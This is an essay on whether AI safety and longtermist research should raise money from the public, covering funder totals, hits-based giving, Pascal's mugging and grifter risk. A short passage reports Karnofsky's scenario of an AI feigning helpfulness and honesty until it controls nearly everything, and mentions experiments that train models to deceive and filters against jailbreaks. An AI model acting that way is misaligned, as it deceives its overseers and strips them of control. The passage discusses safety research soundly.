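# Should AI safety and longtermist research seek donations from the general public?

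## What is the disagreement, and who pays for this work now?

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the harm that could follow if people lose control of it. A small number of very rich people have paid for most of it, on the advice of professional grant evaluators, and the general public seems to have paid for very little. People in and around the field mostly agree that the work deserves money, but they disagree about whether to seek it from the public. Some think open appeals for money would do damage, while others think the field is weak without a broad base of supporters and that a few more billionaire donors would not fix this.

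Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It is one reason to care about AI safety, since a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent every later generation from existing. But someone who thinks an AI system might kill people in the next ten years can support the same research without any opinion about the far future.

Catastrophic-risk work aims to prevent events that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. It includes both AI safety and pandemic prevention. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the area, runs its AI and biosecurity grants out of a single division. Longview Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises wealthy donors, also works on the risk of nuclear war, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*.

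Much of the early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes the movement as combining compassion with evidence and reason, in a definition quoted by Shultz (2026) in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, which attacks the movement. AI safety is one of the movement's causes, but global health gets more of its money.

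Some of the money pays for field-building, which means developing the people, institutions, funds and standing that a new area of work needs. This includes courses, fellowships, office space, and grants to people who want a year to retrain. The argument also depends on the difference between small donors and specialist funders. A small donor is a private individual who gives too little to justify paying for advice or personally investigating each recipient. A specialist funder is a foundation, fund or adviser whose staff investigate applicants and choose among them.

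### Money, attention and political weight

"Going to the public" can mean asking people for money, getting them to notice the problem, or gathering enough of them that politicians have to take account of it. Someone can easily want one of these and not the others.

For example, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 451*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in September 2026, lists things an ordinary reader could do about AI, such as writing to representatives, helping protest groups and signing a pledge to march on Washington. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, will hold the march if 100,000 people sign. Alexander is lukewarm about donations. He thinks billionaires have most of the obvious things covered, except for political candidates and some partisan groups, which cannot take certain kinds of institutional money.

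Attracting public attention can cost money rather than raise it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431* announced a scheme called plzdontkillus, which offered several dozen influencers scholarships to spend July 2026 in Berkeley learning about AI and making videos.

Supporters can give a cause political weight without sharing its reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised a July protest at the offices of San Francisco AI companies and described the participants as roughly half AI safety people and half people from groups opposed to data centres. The data-centre opponents may have no view about losing control of advanced AI, but they still add to the turnout.

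A fund can also raise money almost in private. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations. Longview markets the fund to people considering giving more than $100,000.

An objection to one kind of public support may not apply to another. If the public cannot tell good alignment research from bad, that counts against asking people to choose among research groups, but it has little bearing on whether they should write to their senators.

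### The two cases

People who would leave the funding to specialists point out that much of the work is speculative. Funders often expect most projects to fail and a rare large success to make up for them, so an outsider has trouble telling a good bet that failed from a waste of money. EA Funds, which runs grantmaking funds out of the effective altruism movement, argues that a donor acting alone mostly hears about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need money least. Another argument is that grantmakers are scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient's AI staff in May 2026, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to place tens of billions of dollars, held up by the tiny number of people able to vet projects. On this view, money from the public would have to wait behind theirs. A further concern is grifters,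 people who take money in a cause's name without trying to serve it. Oliver Habryka, who is building a new funding platform, thinks most large philanthropists already fail to give well in the face of grifters and confidence games (quoted in Zvi 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Small donors have less time and information than large ones. Finally, a public appeal has to present the argument in a short and vivid form, and people in this camp fear that this would damage the cause's reputation.

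One argument for seeking public donations is that a field funded by a few fortunes takes on the blind spots of the people who own them. Coefficient has conceded a version of this. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient described its own share of AI safety philanthropy as concentrated and urged other funders to correct its blind spots. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) *We need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 essay, argues that individuals can move quickly and start neglected projects that the largest funders will not. Another concern is the source of the money, since several of the fortunes rise and fall with AI companies. Finally, someone who has given $50 has taken a side, and a legislator can count such people. A few hundred well-paid professionals cannot provide that many supporters,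 however good their research is.

The camps overlap more than these summaries suggest. In a single announcement, EA Funds asks donors of every size for money and argues that specialists should decide where it goes.

### Who used to pay

Private donations funded the earliest AI safety work. MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, had no large foundation behind it and relied on individual sympathisers. Some private donors gave large sums, both in the early years and later. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million.

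AI safety was a tiny field for a long time. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on it in 2017 was about $9 million. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, around 2015, and $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. The OpenAI gift alone is more than three times the $9 million, so the estimate must have left it out or counted only part of it. Early totals for the field depend heavily on which spending is counted as safety.

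Foundations then took over the funding. Tuna and Moskovitz gave through Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune at Skype, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. The FTX Future Fund, which spent Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency wealth, put roughly $32 million into AI safety between February and August 2022. It was gone by November, when the FTX exchange went bankrupt.

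### Who pays now

The table below shows the main funders' AI safety funding for 2025 and 2026. The Coefficient figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover its technical safety, security and field-building work. The other figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a public digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

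| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Smallest gift it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $351M committed | over $1B (own projection) | $250,000 a year |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | $350M (estimate) | $1M a year for its full service; lower for some funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M (estimate) | seeks none |
| Macroscopic | $30M (estimate) | up to $100M (planned) | seeks none |
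| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $20M–$40M (planned) | seeks none |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no published total | $3M (estimate); closing | any size, until it closes |

Some of these figures are much less certain than others. The bulletin estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. One very large gift in the spring could make that estimate badly wrong. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants when the bulletin's compiler guessed $250 million for the year. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including disease research. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare,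 so its $100 million may not all be for AI.

Estimates of how much money Longview Philanthropy directed in 2025 depend on what is counted. Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it directed over $50 million that year, including money for nuclear work. Moore (2026) puts the total at about $30 million in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Moore counts only gifts that pass through an organisation's own accounts, which probably leaves out much of what Longview's clients gave directly on its advice.

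Coefficient's numbers are firmer, but they are commitments, and some of the grants run for years. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. TNW puts Coefficient's expected total for 2026 at $2 billion across all causes, with about half going to global health charities, which leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else. If AI safety commitments alone pass $1 billion, and biosecurity has already had more than $150 million, some of the promised money will presumably be paid after 2026.

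With all those caveats, the 2025 column adds up to about $476 million, and Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three quarters of it. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.7 billion. Coefficient's share of that is a little under 60 per cent, even though its giving is roughly three times its 2025 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### What is left for a small donor

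The largest funders that take outside money are looking for large gifts. Transformer reports that Coefficient's website solicits donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy offers its full service of education, recommendations and reporting to people who give over $1 million a year, but it also invites anyone with more than $100,000 for AI risk to get in touch. Zvi explains that Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, has the same $100,000 minimum for funders.

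The minimums probably have more to do with staff time than with snobbery. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, according to its recruiting post. Over about 250 working days, that is $120,000 a day. An afternoon spent advising someone with $500 could take the place of far more in grants.

A small donor can still use a few pooled funds, which collect many gifts and let specialists choose the recipients. Longview directs smaller donors to its Emerging Challenges Fund, which has had over 2,000 donors. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the obvious choice, but EA Funds is closing it. From 2017 onward, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in that one August. It never relied only on small donors. By its own account, about half of its money in 2022 came from direct donations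 and about 40 per cent from Open Philanthropy. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has about $1 million in seed money and welcomes donors of all sizes.

The alternative is to pick a charity and give to it directly. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) provides a long annotated list of charities, drawn from rounds of reviewing applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Zvi advises people giving modest sums to do only as much research as the size of the gift justifies, particularly if having to do research would stop them from giving at all.

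### How much comes from small donors?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of AI safety money that comes from small donors. The closest source is a survey of more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money on effective altruist lines. It was done by Moore, who works for Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. The organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025 and had around 86,000 donors, up from 69,000 a year earlier. Moore treats the donor count as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because people who give through several organisations can be counted more than once. At nearly all the organisations, a small share of the donors gives a large share of the money.

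These figures put a rough ceiling on the share that small donors supplied. About 30 per cent of the $2 billion, or $600 million, went to reducing catastrophic risks of all kinds. Coefficient supplied some $500 million of that. The other $100 million or so included nothing from GiveWell, which spends only on global health. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview moved around $30 million each, nearly all of it presumably from rich people, which leaves $40 million. Part of that came through Founders Pledge, which serves entrepreneurs, and the Navigation Fund, which is funded by a cryptocurrency fortune. Small donors who gave through these organisations therefore probably supplied well under 7 per cent of the money for reducing catastrophic risks.

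The upper limit is uncertain because Moore's percentages are rough, exclude gifts made directly to charities, and group pandemics and nuclear weapons with AI. Still, an older figure is consistent with it. Giving What We Can's members gave $22.7 million to charity in 2021, and only about a tenth of that went to longtermist causes of any kind.

Moore's survey also gives limited evidence about the trend. Excluding Coefficient and GiveWell, the total grew from $340 million in 2024 to $490 million in 2025, but the share going to catastrophic risks fell from about 30 per cent to about 20 per cent, so the amount stayed close to $100 million. Over the same period, Coefficient's commitments to AI safety more than doubled, from $168 million to $351 million.

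## Why might a case that convinces a specialist fail as a public appeal?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, explained the thinking behind much of this funding in "Hits-based Giving", a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. Hits-based giving means accepting many failures for a rare large success. Venture capitalists work this way, and Karnofsky thought philanthropists had even more reason to do so.

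He compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives 500 deaths prevented in both cases, so a funder who cares only about this average, the expected value, has no reason to prefer either grant.

A donor who funds the certain grant sees a result every time, while a donor who funds the gamble sees nothing nine times out of ten and has to trust someone else's estimate that it had a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance was actually 1 per cent, the grant was worth a tenth as much, but the donor would most likely still see no result.

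Karnofsky expects gambles to do well partly because of past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid almost alone for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. He concedes that these examples are subject to survivorship bias, but replies that there were never many prominent philanthropists to pick from. This only partly answers the objection, since even a few philanthropists can make a great many grants that fail.

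### The checks a hits-based funder gives up

Much of the essay is about rules that are sound elsewhere but that Karnofsky thinks a hits-based funder should drop. One is to insist on strong evidence. Such evidence takes years and money to produce, so a cause that has plenty of it has usually had plenty of funders too. He would also drop the demand for high odds of success, because only strong evidence could justify it. He would drop the expectation of a full written justification too, because he feared that staff who had to defend every grant in public would avoid those with a complicated case that was hard to summarise.

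He was also willing to relax the usual caution about conflicts of interest, citing his own situation as the example. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and a rule against taking advice from friends would have ruled out the people whose opinions he valued most.

People who know nothing about AI can also use these rules to judge a grant, by asking whether a trial exists or whether the grantee lives with the grantmaker. Without such rules they have little to go on, which is one reason people worry about grifters. Karnofsky expected outsiders to see a hits-based funder as overconfident and badly informed, and he accepted that they would sometimes be right.

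Karnofsky thought this drawback was worth accepting because foundations are well placed to support work that takes deep knowledge to appreciate and is hard to justify to a wide audience. Governments and investors have more money, but governments answer to voters and investors need a profit. He adds that issues which are easy to explain to outsiders probably have broad appeal already, so a funder who sticks to them will have trouble finding neglected ones.

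This reasoning is risky on its own, because bad ideas are also hard to justify. Karnofsky guards against this by knowing the field deeply or building a high-trust relationship with someone who does. The argument also depends on the cause being neglected, so it suited AI risk better in 2016 than it does now, when a single funder expects to commit over $1 billion to the area in a year.

Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was mainly for major philanthropists with time to think hard about where to give. Individual donors were free to trust it, but he warned that its write-ups would not always give those who didn't already trust it enough reason to start.

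### Why GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated

GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, recommends charities to donors of all sizes and makes its case differently. According to *Our Approach to Transparency*, it expects to publish a page for every grant it recommends, including the key assumptions and the largest sources of uncertainty. It also keeps old reviews online after revising them and publishes its major mistakes. GiveWell is open about still having to rely on judgement, and it tries to make its judgements public so that other people can criticise them.

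Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a research arm of GiveWell open to any kind of giving opportunity. It took the Open Philanthropy name in 2014 and became a separate organisation in June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the two organisations had different audiences and used very different criteria. He also did not want Open Philanthropy's "significantly more debatable work" to damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial.

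The people who knew both kinds of giving best therefore decided not to offer them to the public under one brand. They stayed on good terms. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces a pledge from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Before the split, Open Philanthropy had tried to explain all its grants in detail, but it had stopped by September 2016. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) reported spending more than 70 hours writing and revising two blog posts about AI risk, on top of other people's time. The posts still gave only a broad outline of the argument. GiveWell looks for cases that it can make from "publicly disclosable and verifiable information", but Open Philanthropy had dropped that requirement in order to consider riskier work.

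Readers who could not see the whole argument also seldom had useful criticisms of it, so Karnofsky relied on specialists for those. Publicity was risky too. Opponents can learn what a policy grantee plans to do from a detailed account of the grant, and Karnofsky expected some readers to think him alarmist and others to think him obsessed with technology when he wrote about AI. Open Philanthropy went on publishing the date, amount and recipient of most grants, and wrote at length about many of them, but it no longer tried to let outsiders follow the reasoning behind every one.

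Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of that year's posts, shows how much an outsider would have been missing. In it, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His estimate relied heavily on long private discussions with three technical advisers, all close friends. (One was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.) Karnofsky did not expect the post to convince people. He thought readers would have to become experts, or form their own high-trust relationships with experts, to share his view of the technical problems.

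Somebody with $200 to give is unlikely to do either. But Open Philanthropy also relied on other people's judgment. It co-funded a round of AI grants in 2015 for which a panel of experts chose the recipients, and Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he would have refused to take part if his own nontechnical staff had chosen them. Unlike a small donor, he had the time and contacts to work out whom to trust.

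### Can a donor judge by results?

A donor might hope to judge a fund by its record instead of its reasoning. Suppose 10 per cent of a good fund's grants succeed, compared with 5 per cent of a mediocre fund's. If each success prevents 5,000 deaths, as in Karnofsky's example, the good fund prevents an average of 500 deaths per grant and the mediocre one 250, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

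Each fund now makes 20 grants. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, for the good fund and 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, for the mediocre fund. The table gives the chances of the other possible records.

| Successes in 20 grants | Good fund (10% each) | Mediocre fund (5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 36% |
| One | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 29% | 19% |
| Three or more | 32% | 8% |

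The mediocre fund is only about three times as likely as the good one to fail 20 times in a row. After seeing 20 straight failures, a donor who began with no idea which kind of fund this was should still think there is a one in four chance it is the good one.

A single success can mislead. A fund with exactly one is somewhat more likely to be mediocre than good, but it can still advertise that success to donors. Three or more successes would be decent evidence that a fund is good, but even the good fund has that many only about a third of the time.

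More grants would make it easier to tell a good fund from a mediocre one. After roughly 145 grants, a good fund's record will, on average, favour the conclusion that it is good by 20 to 1. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, from which we would expect about 82 successes if the fund were good and about 41 if it were mediocre. So a long-lived fund can have a large enough record, provided someone can tell which grants succeeded.

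Showing donors what their money achieved is much harder for AI safety than for malaria. A success may be a catastrophe that never happens, and nobody can point to the grant that prevented it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that hits-based grants, especially those meant to reduce catastrophic risks, offer less chance to learn and adjust, though he thinks the possible benefits can make up for it. As evidence that early AI grants succeeded, he cites MATS, a training programme that has taught hundreds of people, more than 80 per cent of whom went on to work in AI safety and security. This is a real result that donors can understand, but it measures how many people entered the field, not how much their work improved safety.

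Specialists can also find it hard to summarise their achievements. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger admits that he struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record crisply. When his staff listed its biggest successes, the first item was more than 100,000 lives saved by evidence-backed global health grants.

### The Pascal's wager objection

A small chance of an enormous benefit reminds many people of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it makes sense to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward for being right would be infinite. In a modern version, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. However little the victim believes the promise, the mugger can always name a benefit large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Critics think appeals for AI safety rely on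 the same reasoning. If the possible loss includes every future generation, almost any probability seems to justify a donation, and that reasoning could justify donating to nearly anything.

The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is in the next decade, gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. The post's own estimate is about 1 per cent, which it says is also an ordinary number, roughly the share of people who are native Korean speakers. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same point about risks of 1 in 1,000.

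These estimates come from a skewed sample, as noted in the first post, because people who conclude that AI will soon kill everyone tend to take jobs trying to stop it. The estimates also measure something different from Karnofsky's 10 per cent, which was the chance that transformative AI would arrive at all. He expected its effects to be good on the whole and thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely.

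Karnofsky had once rejected some arguments for working on AI risk because they resembled Pascal's mugging. He still thought "Nobody can prove that the probability is very low" was a bad reason to act. He changed his mind because he had since done a long investigation and could list findings that would have pushed his estimate below 10 per cent. This seems a fair distinction, but it does not help a public appeal much, because a reader who has not seen the investigation cannot tell a carefully tested 10 per cent from a made-up one.

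A better version of the objection doesn't depend on the size of the risk. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, bases it on the chance of making a difference. A stranger who offers to prevent a disaster that is 50 per cent likely is still a mugger if he almost certainly can't prevent it. The post still argues that most readers have a reasonable chance of influencing events, since they are only a few acquaintances away from politicians and the heads of AI companies. A commenter adds that many tiny contributions can amount to a large one, so it would be silly for everybody to refuse because each is tiny.

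To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and that ten million people each gave $100 to fund it. Each donor would have a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, which sounds like Pascal's mugging, even though their combined chance of one in 1,000 does not. With about eight billion people alive, each $100 would prevent 0.8 deaths on average, or one death per $125, without counting future generations. Berger puts the cost of saving a life through well-studied health programmes at around $5,000, which is 40 times as much.

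This comparison depends on the figure of a tenth of a percentage point. If the true figure is a fortieth of that, the two kinds of gift are equally good, and nobody can measure the difference between the two figures. The effect could even be negative. Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also warns of the optimizer's curse, which is that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. The problem gets worse as the estimates get more speculative.

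So the objection is a poor reason to ignore AI risk, but it has some force against a request for money. The person asking needs to show that the money would change something. A short appeal has room for little beyond the size of the disaster, so it can easily sound like the mugger's.

### Paying for work one cannot check

The public already pays for a lot of research it cannot evaluate. Very few taxpayers could judge a grant application in cancer biology or find an error in a climate model. If the public could fund only research it was able to evaluate, most publicly funded science would have to stop.

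Taxpayers can rely on several institutions instead of judging research themselves. Panels of scientists review applications, and rival laboratories have an incentive to find each other's mistakes. Regulators require trials before a new drug goes on sale. Governments set up a standing international panel to assess climate research and report on what scientists agree about. AI safety has some of these checks, including expert reviewers and published research that others can challenge, but it has no equivalent of a drug trial to test whether a project made a catastrophe less likely.

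Taxpayers have no choice about paying, so public research budgets show only that voters tolerate spending they can't check, not that they would donate the money themselves. Medical charities raise large sums from donations, but for diseases that many of their donors have seen firsthand.

GiveWell's donors give voluntarily, and they check less than you might expect from its transparency policy. GiveWell offers a Top Charities Fund for people who want high confidence in their donation, and an All Grants Fund for people who will accept more risk for a higher expected impact. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that donors gave $154 million to the All Grants Fund and $126 million to the Top Charities Fund. A year earlier, the Top Charities Fund received slightly more. About 95 per cent of the money GiveWell raised in 2025 came with no instruction to support a particular charity.

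Very rich people account for most of those totals. The 39 donors who gave $1 million or more supplied $360 million of the $496 million donated through GiveWell, while about 23,000 people who gave less than $1,000 supplied $6 million. The small donors may have preferred the safer fund. Still, even people who write about effective giving often don't look into charities themselves. In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Scott Alexander describes resolving every year to research neglected charities and then, in late December, giving to whichever one GiveWell ranks first.

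It seems that published reasoning can earn donors' trust even if few of them read it, because they know that critics could. In 2022, GiveWell ran a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. It also revisits selected grants, typically after two or three years, and publishes a comparison of its predictions with the results. A reputation earned this way can carry over to riskier grants.

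This counts against the idea that the public will only fund sure things. But the All Grants Fund is an easier test than AI safety would be, because its grants are mostly for health and poverty programmes, where outcomes such as vaccinations or deaths can show up within a few years. For a hits-based funder without such outcomes, Karnofsky suggested in a 2016 essay that people look at whether the funder admits its doubts and avoids deceiving people, or is arrogantly sure of itself and dismissive of other people's causes. Outsiders can observe some of this, although a clever fraud could fake good behaviour for a while.

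### Is the case easier to explain now?

In 2016, fundraisers for AI safety would have been asking the public to worry about machines that did not exist. Karnofsky wrote that year that the risks he had in mind did not apply to existing AI systems, and that transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away. His main reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work on the problem so early, and he saw few projects that were ready to fund.

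Karnofsky described a very different situation in 2025, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. By then he could list 39 projects that excited him, many with measurable goals. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive and then test whether a detection method catches it. They can also build a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and count how many still get through. Donors can follow results like these without a technical background.

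Karnofsky has reasons to be enthusiastic about such work, since he had joined Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and has a large financial stake in it. But the experiments he describes do not depend on his word. The public also has first-hand experience of the technology, since someone a fundraiser approaches in 2026 has probably used a chatbot and may well have seen it make something up.

The catastrophic part of the case is still hard to demonstrate. In the same interview, Karnofsky points out that an AI system that wanted to take control might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. If so, the most convincing evidence might appear too late or never. A method that catches models trained to deceive could also miss one that learned to deceive on its own.

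A donor also can't learn from a list of 39 worthwhile projects which of two laboratories would do one of them well, or whether a larger funder is about to pay for it anyway. To answer those questions, the donor still needs the knowledge and contacts that Karnofsky was relying on in 2016.

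## Does money for unmeasurable work attract grifters?

One reader responded to Scott Alexander's 2023 defence of effective altruism by saying that a field without measurable outcomes will attract scammers, much as the priesthood did in the past. The reader argued that only measurable outcomes give donors lasting protection, so the movement should keep to causes where it can measure something.

Donors who can measure results don't need to worry about motives. In another online argument about grift, someone pointed out that a person buying a pizza doesn't need the cashier to care about their diet, since they can see whether the toppings are right. A donor who funds a year of research into whether AI systems might deceive their makers has nothing comparable to check. They have to go by whether the researcher seems to be trying, which a grifter can fake.

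The reader's claim mixes two different problems, theft and worthless work. A dishonest bookkeeper can rob a malaria charity as easily as an AI safety group, and an auditor has a fair chance of noticing in either case. But if the money goes on salaries as promised and the staff produce nothing useful, an auditor would find nothing wrong. AI safety is much more exposed to this second problem than a charity that hands out bed nets.

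### How a few grifters could take over

Ben Kuhn made the most developed version of the argument in May 2022. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a December 2025 essay on an effective altruism forum, lists his post among several from that spring that expressed worry. Money was unusually plentiful in early 2022 because the FTX Future Fund had just started giving it away.

Kuhn thought grifters do more harm than just taking money, because they also damage the organisations around them. He therefore rejected a calculation that counts only the lost money. On that calculation, if grifters took half the money, the movement would do half as much good. That would hurt less than picking the wrong projects, since the best projects may be many times better than ordinary ones.

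Much of his reasoning came from *Moral Mazes*, a book about managers in large corporations. Managers who care about the company's purpose sometimes pass up a promotion for the company's sake, so they tend to rise more slowly than managers who want promotion above everything and put everything into getting it. Careerists who reach the top then try to get rid of honest colleagues, who are harder to predict and might endanger them. They can usually get away with this because senior managers learn most of what they know from their subordinates, who can hide bad news.

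Kuhn gave an example from a friend's company, where several senior people signed a memo warning that promoting a certain manager would be a disaster. The company refused the promotion, then granted it in the next round.

Kuhn expected something similar in a charitable movement. Grifters work only at getting money and power, so they should be better at it than people who are also trying to improve the world. They prefer to work with other grifters, who are less likely to expose them, and they have a reason to confuse anyone trying to find out which projects work. Many honest people find such a movement unpleasant and leave. He concluded that, without countermeasures, grifters would end up with nearly all the money.

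One reader of his post thought that a group would get almost nothing done once half its members were grifters, because even the honest members would have terrible information. Another argued that donors who notice the grift stop trusting new organisations, and then miss some of the best ones.

Some arithmetic makes it clearer what the argument depends on. Suppose that funding comes in rounds and that grifters win it at (1 + s) times the honest rate, where s is their advantage. Suppose also that funders catch a share d of the grifters in each round and cut them off. The ratio of grifters to honest people is then multiplied each round by

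(1 + s)(1 − d)

and grifters gain ground only if this is greater than 1.

If grifters have a 25 per cent advantage (s = 0.25) and start with 5 per cent of the funding, the ratio of their funding to everyone else's is 1 to 19. If nobody catches them, that ratio grows by a factor of 1.25 each round, and they hold half the funding after about 13 rounds. Catching 20 per cent of them each round keeps their share at 5 per cent, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Catching more than 20 per cent makes their share shrink.

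| Grifters caught each round | Grifters' share after 13 rounds | After 26 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 95% |
| 10% | 20% | 53% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 1% | 0.2% |

The other parts of Kuhn's argument make the problem harder. If 5 per cent of the honest people leave in disgust each round, funders have to catch more than 24 per cent of the grifters instead of 20. The loss of information matters more, because funders rely on honest colleagues for tips. Suppose they would catch 30 per cent of grifters in an almost entirely honest field, and that this rate falls in proportion to the honest share. Funders would still catch more than 20 per cent while grifters made up less than a third of the field, so the grifters' share would shrink. Above a third, the grifters would take over.

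Nobody has measured s or d for AI safety, and the model has no fixed round length. If a round is a year, a small problem takes more than a decade to become a large one, even with no detection. Kuhn's bleak conclusion applies to a field that does nothing about grift, and a modest effort can be enough if it starts early. He still thought more funding was probably very good on balance.

### The evidence is mostly anecdotes

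The best-known warning is "The Vultures Are Circling", an April 2022 post by someone writing as CitizenTen. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes it at length. CitizenTen described people boasting online that they had got grants by pretending to care about a cause, and groups on the chat service Discord formed to game the admissions process. One fellowship was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions attached.

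CitizenTen worried mostly about who would apply, while Kuhn worried about who would rise. A change in who applies can do damage even if the people judging the applications are as careful as before. For example, a fund might accept 20 per cent of sincere applicants and 5 per cent of pretenders. If 950 sincere applicants and 50 pretenders apply, it funds 190 sincere people and two or three pretenders, so pretenders are about 1 per cent of its grantees. If word gets round and 950 pretenders apply alongside the same 950 sincere applicants, 47 or 48 pretenders get through and make up 20 per cent of the grantees.

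It is much less clear that anything like this happened. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen cited hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and said the behaviour was not yet common at all. Kuhn's evidence was similar. Several people had told him about others who said that a few of the right words would get you free things. He had also met someone with a large grant who admitted that the case for it was tenuous by the donors' own standards, though Kuhn still expected the work to do a lot of good.

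Kuhn could recall the movement expelling one grifter, the head of a nonprofit called Intentional Insights. The nonprofit wrote articles and social media posts to promote effective giving and other ideas to a wide audience, and had little to do with AI. *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) described how it made itself look more popular and better connected than it was. Its paid contractors left admiring comments under its posts as though they had no connection to it. It also kept listing Giving What We Can as an active collaborator for months after that group's director asked it to stop claiming the group's support.

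Intentional Insights' figures were also badly wrong. One document implied that its articles on another charity's blog regularly brought in about 600 donations each, but that charity put the likely total from all of them at two or three. The inflated number came from a reference letter by one of the charity's former employees, and Intentional Insights used it in fundraising without a basic check. An impact report mentioned the 65 million views of *TIME*'s website beside an article that had sent 132 clicks to the charities it recommended.

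This case fits poorly with the view that measurement protects donors. Intentional Insights had plenty of measurements, such as likes, followers and shares, but several were false or meaningless. They became useful only when outsiders compared them with other people's records. GiveWell has done more than almost any other organisation to make charities measurable, yet Kaufman and colleagues also mention that its founders posed as unconnected supporters of it in its first year. GiveWell's board demoted one of them and fined each $5,000.

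It is also hard to say whether Intentional Insights was run by a grifter. The long list of complaints does not include theft. The group's head had promised to give a tenth of his income to charity, and some of his contractors gave part of their wages back to the group. He may well have believed in what he was doing and exaggerated because he thought it would help the cause.

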